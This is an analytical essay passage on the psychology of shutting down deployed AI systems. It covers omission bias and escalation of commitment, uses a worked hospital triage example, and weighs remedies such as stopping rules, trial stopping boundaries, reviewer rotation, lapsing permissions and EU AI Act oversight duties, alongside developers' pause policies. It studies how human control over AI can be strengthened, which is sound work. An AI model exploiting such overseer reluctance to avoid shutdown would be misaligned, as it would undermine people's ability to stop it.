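| 1 | 82 students in Hong Kong | 0.62 (0.18 to 1.06) |
| 2 | 166 Americans online | 0.27 (−0.03 to 0.58) |
| 3 | 299 Americans online | 0.31 (0.03 to 0.59) |
| 4 | 229 students in Hong Kong | 0.41 (0.09 to 0.73) |

The largest effect came from the smallest experiment, which excluded 22 of its original 104 participants for misunderstanding the instructions. In the fourth experiment, participants answered twice, before and after imagining how they would feel about success and failure. The first answers gave an effect of 0.27, and using them would lower the pooled estimate from 0.37 to about 0.33, which hardly changes the conclusion.

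The two versions of the story differed in more than the default. In the version where the project continued by default, the company had already set aside the whole budget, and in the first experiment stopping would also "violate" a long-term commitment. Both details should have made people more willing to continue, but people were less willing to continue in that version, so these differences are unlikely to explain the result.

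Participants also rated, from 0 to 5, whether it is generally better to act in such situations. The average was about 3.6 when acting meant stopping and just over 3 when it meant continuing. The urge to act therefore seems stronger when acting is the cautious choice, which is encouraging for systems that run until someone stops them.

In the triage example, suppose a bad report leaves *a* at −2 for a system that runs until stopped and at +2 for one whose permission lapses. After twelve approvals with steady growth, the thresholds would be 28% and 36%. At a 30% probability of a fault, the manager would shut down the first system and renew the second. But the size of this reversal is a guess, because there is no way to convert the 0.37 that Feldman and Wong found into units of harm to patients.

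Their participants also faced a single round of bad news. Rubin, Brockner and colleagues (1980), in *Factors Affecting Entry into Psychological Traps*, varied how people continued over a series of decisions. In their first experiment, people paid for each tick of a counter in the hope of winning cash. At each decision point, some had to signal that they wanted to go on, while others went on by doing nothing. This difference did not affect how deeply they became trapped. In the second experiment, the experimenters periodically stopped some people working on a crossword puzzle to ask if they wanted to continue, and left others alone. Those left alone became more deeply trapped.

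One reading is that being asked to decide matters more than which answer is the default. A manager who reviews a system every month is already being asked to do so. The first result could also mean that reluctance to act and an urge to act cancelled each other out, or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

Two techniques that each increase compliance can also fail when combined. A Macmillan psychology textbook describes a door-to-door appeal for an AIDS foundation, run by Bell and colleagues (1994). Giving people something first worked, and so did making a small request first, but doing both did not. Perhaps people who had just received a gift saw their small favour as repayment rather than as a sign of their own generosity. A vendor that gave the hospital a free upgrade before asking for a small extension might weaken the effect of that first approval in the same way.

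### Counting the same reluctance twice

Adding up published effects would probably exaggerate the total. Suppose one experiment on omission bias and another on status quo bias each find a reluctance worth 2. Adding them gives a threshold of 28% before any approvals. If both experiments used a system that keeps running by default, they may have measured the same reluctance, in which case the threshold would be 24%. Ritov and Baron found that attachment to the present state is largely reluctance to act, so the two effects could well overlap in this way.

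The history term has the same problem. The foot-in-the-door effect, self-justification and sunk costs could all partly reflect a wish to be consistent. If they do, b is smaller than the sum of their separate estimates.

Experiments that vary two causes at once can show whether they combine, but the results for escalation are mixed. Staw found that responsibility for a choice increased further investment mainly when the choice had gone badly. In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, which repeated his task with 400 people online, those responsible for the first choice gave the same division more money than others did, by $1.4 million after bad results and $2.5 million after good ones. This is closer to the formula, where an earlier approval adds to the discomfort of shutting down with or without bad news, though people may simply have preferred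 the division they picked. The same researchers failed to replicate an experiment by Wong and Kwong in which responsibility and the possibility of regret had both increased escalation.

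## Review procedures meant to make stopping easier

Hospitals, banks and drug trials already use procedures that could make it easier for an overseer to shut down an AI system. Some would mainly reduce the overseer's reluctance to act, while others would mainly reduce her attachment to earlier approvals. Any of them can also lead her to shut down a system worth keeping.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule is a condition for shutdown written before the evidence comes in, such as "shut the system down if it ranks more than 40 gravely ill patients as low priority in a month". It is meant to reduce escalation, because the manager commits to the condition before she has any bad news to explain away. If she writes the rule at the first review, her later approvals can't influence the condition.

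Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people respond to evidence about a losing project. One of the three most effective was to set a minimum target and change policy if the project missed it.

Stopping rules seem to work better when someone other than the decision-maker sets them. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested five decision aids on senior executives facing a failing product launch. Rules that the executives set for themselves at launch did little to reduce their commitment to the product. A predetermined rule that they hadn't set themselves worked better, though it didn't remove their bias toward continuing. A hospital might therefore do better to have a safety committee write the rule for shutting down an AI system than to leave it to the system's manager.

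A rule can also make a poor result look better. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 business students a case about a company that makes emission valves for cars. Two years after launch, a new valve had 23.75% of the market, less than the company had planned. Some students had read a rule that the company should drop the product if its share was below 25%. They were more likely to continue with the valve than students who had no rule.

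Liang's explanation is that the rule became a goal in itself, and an attractive one because it was so close. Students who had inherited the product from someone else reacted the same way, rating the company's goal as more attainable with the rule (5.57 on a nine-point scale) than without it (4.53). A triage manager with a limit of 40 missed patients might likewise see a monthly figure of 42 as nearly meeting a target.

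Spending limits can make people stop too early. Chip Heath (1995) found that people who had set a budget tended to stop when they reached it, even if the next payment would have brought in more than it cost. He argued that people keep putting money into failing projects mainly when they have no budget or can't easily track their spending. Licence fees are easy to track because they appear on invoices, but somebody at the hospital would have to keep a running total of harm to patients.

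Simple rules also fit some situations better than others. "Shut down after any incident report" is right in the first month of the triage example. After two clean months, a report leaves the probability of a fault at only 10%, and following the rule would give up an expected gain of 5 in the last month. But if sound systems can develop faults, that probability is about 39%, and the rule is right because continuing would have an expected loss of 9.5. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to judge in advance whether the hospital's system could develop a fault later.

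### Repeated looks in clinical trials

Clinical trials have a more refined stopping rule. An independent committee reviews the results several times and can recommend ending the trial early. Each extra review raises the chance that a random difference will seem alarming at some point. If the committee reviewed the results five times and applied the usual 5% standard each time, the chance of a false alarm would be about 14%.

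O'Brien and Fleming (1979) proposed a stopping boundary that starts very high and then falls. At the kth of K planned looks at the data, the committee stops the trial if the difference between the groups, measured in standard errors, exceeds C√(K/k). For five looks and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, C is about 2.04.

Suppose several hospitals randomly assign equal numbers of patients to triage with or without the software, and count how many in each group come to serious harm. For uncommon events, the difference measured in standard errors is roughly the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum.

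| Look | Harmed with software | Harmed without | Difference in standard errors | Boundary | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 2.00 | 4.56 | Continue |
| 2 | 120 | 80 | 2.83 | 3.23 | Continue |
| 3 | 180 | 120 | 3.46 | 2.63 | Stop |

The boundaries for the fourth and fifth looks would have been 2.28 and 2.04. A committee that applied the ordinary standard of 1.96 would have stopped at the first look, when the software group had 20 more harmed patients than the other group. With the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, it would have stopped when the gap was 60. Trials often use a looser boundary for harm than for benefit, and a hospital probably should too.

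The boundary falls as the trial goes on, much as the rational manager's threshold falls when her licence nears its end, but for a different reason. O'Brien and Fleming were controlling false alarms, and their formula does not include how much harm a faulty month does or who made the earlier decisions to continue. A new committee would therefore use the same boundary as one that had made those decisions.

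Trial monitoring committees usually treat stopping boundaries as guidelines and sometimes override them. In CHARM, a large trial of the heart failure drug candesartan, an interim analysis found a large enough reduction in deaths among patients taking the drug to meet the guideline for stopping early. The committee let the trial continue. By the end, 23% of patients taking the drug had died, compared with 25% of the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The decision to continue looks sensible because the early result had exaggerated the benefit.

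A triage manager who overrides her own rule could give reasons that sound just as good. One safeguard would be to require agreement from someone who has never approved the system.

### AI developers' conditions for pausing

Some AI developers have written stopping rules for themselves. One of the best known was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which matched levels of model capability with the safeguards they would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

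Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the new version replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses. One executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

If rivals would build equally risky models anyway, a pause would prevent less harm than the company had expected, which could be a legitimate reason to revise the rule. But a commitment to pause has to withstand competitive pressure, and a company that can rewrite its rule when following it becomes a disadvantage is only weakly bound by it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

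Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can also be difficult. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. That threshold called for a written case about the risks of misalignment rather than an automatic pause, but a pause rule would face the same difficulty. The more its trigger depends on judgement, the more a reviewer's reluctance can influence the result.

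Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development when the policy didn't require it to, though the clarification doesn't commit it to doing so.

On 30 November, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Anthropic was postponing the initial training of its next model from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

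A developer without a binding pause rule may still choose to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but adds that the company would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. This stopping rule depends heavily on the beliefs of people who have approved every earlier model.

Other developers have also kept some flexibility. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI nevertheless held back GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases involve decisions to train or release new models, so they provide little evidence about how well a written rule would work for a system already in use.

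### A different person at later reviews

Bringing in a new reviewer directly targets history dependence but would do little about omission bias, status quo bias or a general dislike of waste.

The field evidence comes mostly from banks. In *Banking on commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that closer monitoring and changes of decision-maker both reduced escalation in commercial lending. But a procedure meant to expose bad loans also gave some lenders a reason to hide them. These lenders avoided downgrading a borrower's risk rating when a downgrade would have led the organisation to intervene, and they increased their commitment to those borrowers.

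The same thing could happen in the triage example if the hospital appointed a new reviewer whenever the manager rated the software "high risk", because she could keep control by rating it "medium". Changing reviewers on fixed dates would remove this incentive, since her rating would no longer trigger the change, but the hospital would then have to carry out some handovers when nothing was wrong.

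Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior managers predicted larger provisions for bad loans and larger write-offs. The new managers may have been less attached to the loans, but they also had a motive to declare losses early, while they could still blame their predecessors. A new triage manager might shut down a sound AI system for the same reason.

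In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, introducing a new decision-maker was marginally more effective than a predetermined rule, but again some of the bias remained. Some newcomers may have favoured the original choice, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that this preference alone was enough to make people persist with it. Promoting a deputy who had argued for buying the software might therefore change very little.

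Keeping the original decision maker can even be better than replacing them. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented a project's initial information in real options format, which treats an investment as a series of later choices, such as whether to expand or abandon it. People who had taken part in the first decision saw later bad news as more negative and more important, and they escalated their commitment less. If this carries over to AI systems, a hospital could gain more from describing withdrawal as a normal option on the original purchase form than from replacing the manager. Keeping her would also retain her knowledge of the system, which a successor would need time to acquire.

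### Permission that lapses unless renewed

A permission that expires makes shutdown the default, so omission bias no longer favours continuing. It also guards against neglect, because someone has to renew the permission each time to keep the system running.

Researchers disagree about how large default effects are. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would choose an option when there is no default, an effect of that size means about 77% would choose it when it is the default.

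A much larger meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues (2022) covered many kinds of nudge, meaning changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. It found an average effect of 0.43, with larger effects for defaults. Maier and colleagues (2022) then reanalysed the data to correct for studies that researchers never published because they found no effect. Their corrected average was 0.04, which would move that 50% only to about 52%. This average covered all nudges, though, and they judged the evidence inconclusive for the category that includes defaults.

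Defaults can matter in some settings, as the Harvard health plans and academic pensions suggest. But 0.68 is probably too high as a general estimate of their effect, and the effect may be even smaller for a manager who has to discuss the decision every month.

The invented numbers from the triage example illustrate how the remedies might combine. At the last review before the licence expires, the correct threshold is 20%. The table shows the manager's own threshold after twelve approvals, both if each approval adds the same amount to her reluctance to stop and if each adds half as much as the one before.

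| Arrangement | Each approval adds the same | Each adds half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| Same manager, system runs until stopped | 36% | just under 26% |
| New reviewer | 24% | 24% |
| Permission lapses unless renewed | 28% | just under 18% |
| New reviewer and lapsing permission | 16% | 16% |

If reluctance grows steadily, either a new reviewer or a lapsing permission brings the shutdown threshold closer to 20%, but using both lowers it too far. At an 18% probability of a fault, for example, running the system for another month is worth 1 on average, but the new reviewer would still let the permission lapse. If reluctance levels off quickly, a lapsing permission is too strict even when the experienced manager decides.

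Shutting down too readily may still be a less serious error than renewing too readily. With no remedy and steady growth, the worst wrong renewal loses 8 on average (10 minus 18, at a fault probability of 36%), while the worst wrong shutdown with both remedies gives up only 2. But changing the reviewer alone would also limit the loss to at most 2, so in this example the lapsing permission adds nothing once the hospital has made that change. If far more systems had a fault probability between 16% and 20% than between 20% and 24%, using both remedies would do more harm than changing the reviewer alone.

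A bad report could change this calculation, because the urge to act that Feldman and Wong found would then favour renewal. An expiring permission also creates the risk that an emergency department loses software it depends on because the manager is ill on the renewal date. The hospital would therefore need a deputy with authority to renew and a tested plan for working without the system.

### Judging the decision, and naming the alternatives

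Some of the pressure to continue a project comes from how a hospital judges its managers. A reviewer who expects to be punished if the project fails has a reason to keep it going in the hope that it recovers. Judging her by how she reached the decision, rather than by the outcome, is meant to remove that reason.

In the triage example, judging decisions by their outcomes can be misleading. At a fault probability of 36%, renewing for a last month loses 8 on average, but the system is sound 64% of the time, so a hospital that looked only at outcomes would approve of most of these bad decisions. At 10%, renewing is correct, but the hospital would still blame one manager in ten for a faulty system.

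Simonson and Staw found that evaluating people on their decision process was among the three most effective ways to reduce escalation. This result may not be robust, because later researchers found no effect when they repeated the experiment with materials and a procedure as close as possible to the original. They also found no effect in a second experiment with a larger sample and a stronger form of accountability.

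The remaining procedure in Simonson and Staw's top three was to make bad outcomes less threatening. Barton and colleagues tested a similar idea in a working organisation by reducing the risk that came with a project's failure, but the results did not support it.

Judging managers by their decision process may still be fairer to them, regardless of its effect on escalation. However, it requires assessors who understand the system, and it could encourage managers to focus on good documentation instead of good decisions.

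Northcraft and Neale (1986) found that people were less inclined to persist with a losing project when the experimenters spelled out its opportunity costs, meaning what the same resources could achieve elsewhere. A monthly report could state what the hospital would do if it shut the triage software down, such as pay for extra nurses with the licence fee.

Naming the alternative changes the correct threshold as well as the presentation. If the extra nurses would be worth 3 a month, the manager should continue only when the system is worth more than 3, so the correct threshold falls from 20% to 14%. If stopping felt like a loss of 8 to her, her own threshold would fall from 36% to 30%, which is still 16 percentage points too lenient. In this model, naming the alternative gives her better information but doesn't reduce her bias. It could also mislead her if the alternative weren't available,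 for example because the hospital couldn't recruit the nurses.

### Fewer, weightier reviews

Another option is to replace many routine reviews with a few thorough ones. This is meant to reduce approval fatigue, and if each approval makes the manager more reluctant to stop the system, it also slows the growth of that reluctance. If each approval raises her threshold by the same amount, twelve monthly approvals would raise it from 24% to 36% over a year, while four quarterly approvals would raise it only to 28%.

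This assumes that a quarterly approval commits her no more than a monthly one. It might commit her more, because she would spend longer on it and defend it before more people. Some studies of foot-in-the-door requests found larger effects when the first act was more demanding. If each quarterly approval added three times as much reluctance as a monthly one, the threshold after a year would be 36%, the same as with monthly approvals.

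Fewer reviews also mean fewer chances to stop. In the two-month example, being able to stop after an incident report raised the value of continuing from −2 to 4.3, so cancelling the review between the two months would lower that value by about 6.3. The hospital could avoid most of this loss by scheduling reviews every quarter and calling an extra one whenever a serious incident occurred.

In Rubin, Brockner and colleagues' crossword experiment, people became more deeply trapped when nobody stopped them to ask if they wanted to continue. The manager of an AI system with quarterly reviews could similarly leave it running between reviews without ever deciding to. No experiment has directly compared frequent light reviews with rare thorough ones for this kind of decision.

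In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its scheduled safety evaluations from three months to six, after completing one set three days late. It explained that the delay had improved the tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Better tests could well be worth the wait, but the change also doubled the time a new danger might go unnoticed between scheduled evaluations.

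### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for triaging emergency patients. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
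- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 also requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If these organisations have reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

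These obligations do not yet apply, because in July 2026 the EU postponed their start from August 2026. The new date for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage, is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI embedded in products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* notes that the later date covers regulated products such as medical devices. A triage system's deadline could therefore depend on how it is classified.

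Article 14 mostly addresses whether an overseer is able to stop a system. That is valuable because a safe halt reduces the actual disruption from shutdown. If better design cut the disruption in the triage example from 5 to 1, the correct threshold at the last review would fall from 30% to 22%. For a manager whose reluctance and earlier approvals weighed as much as 8 more units of disruption, the threshold would fall from 46% to 38%, so she would stop sooner than before but still much later than she should.

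Article 14 mentions only one psychological bias, automation bias, which concerns trust in the machine's output. A manager could distrust the software's recommendations and still be reluctant to reverse her own twelve approvals. Article 26 goes further because it can require the hospital to suspend use of the system. But someone there must first conclude that there is reason to think the system presents a risk. If that person is the manager, her reluctance could delay that conclusion.
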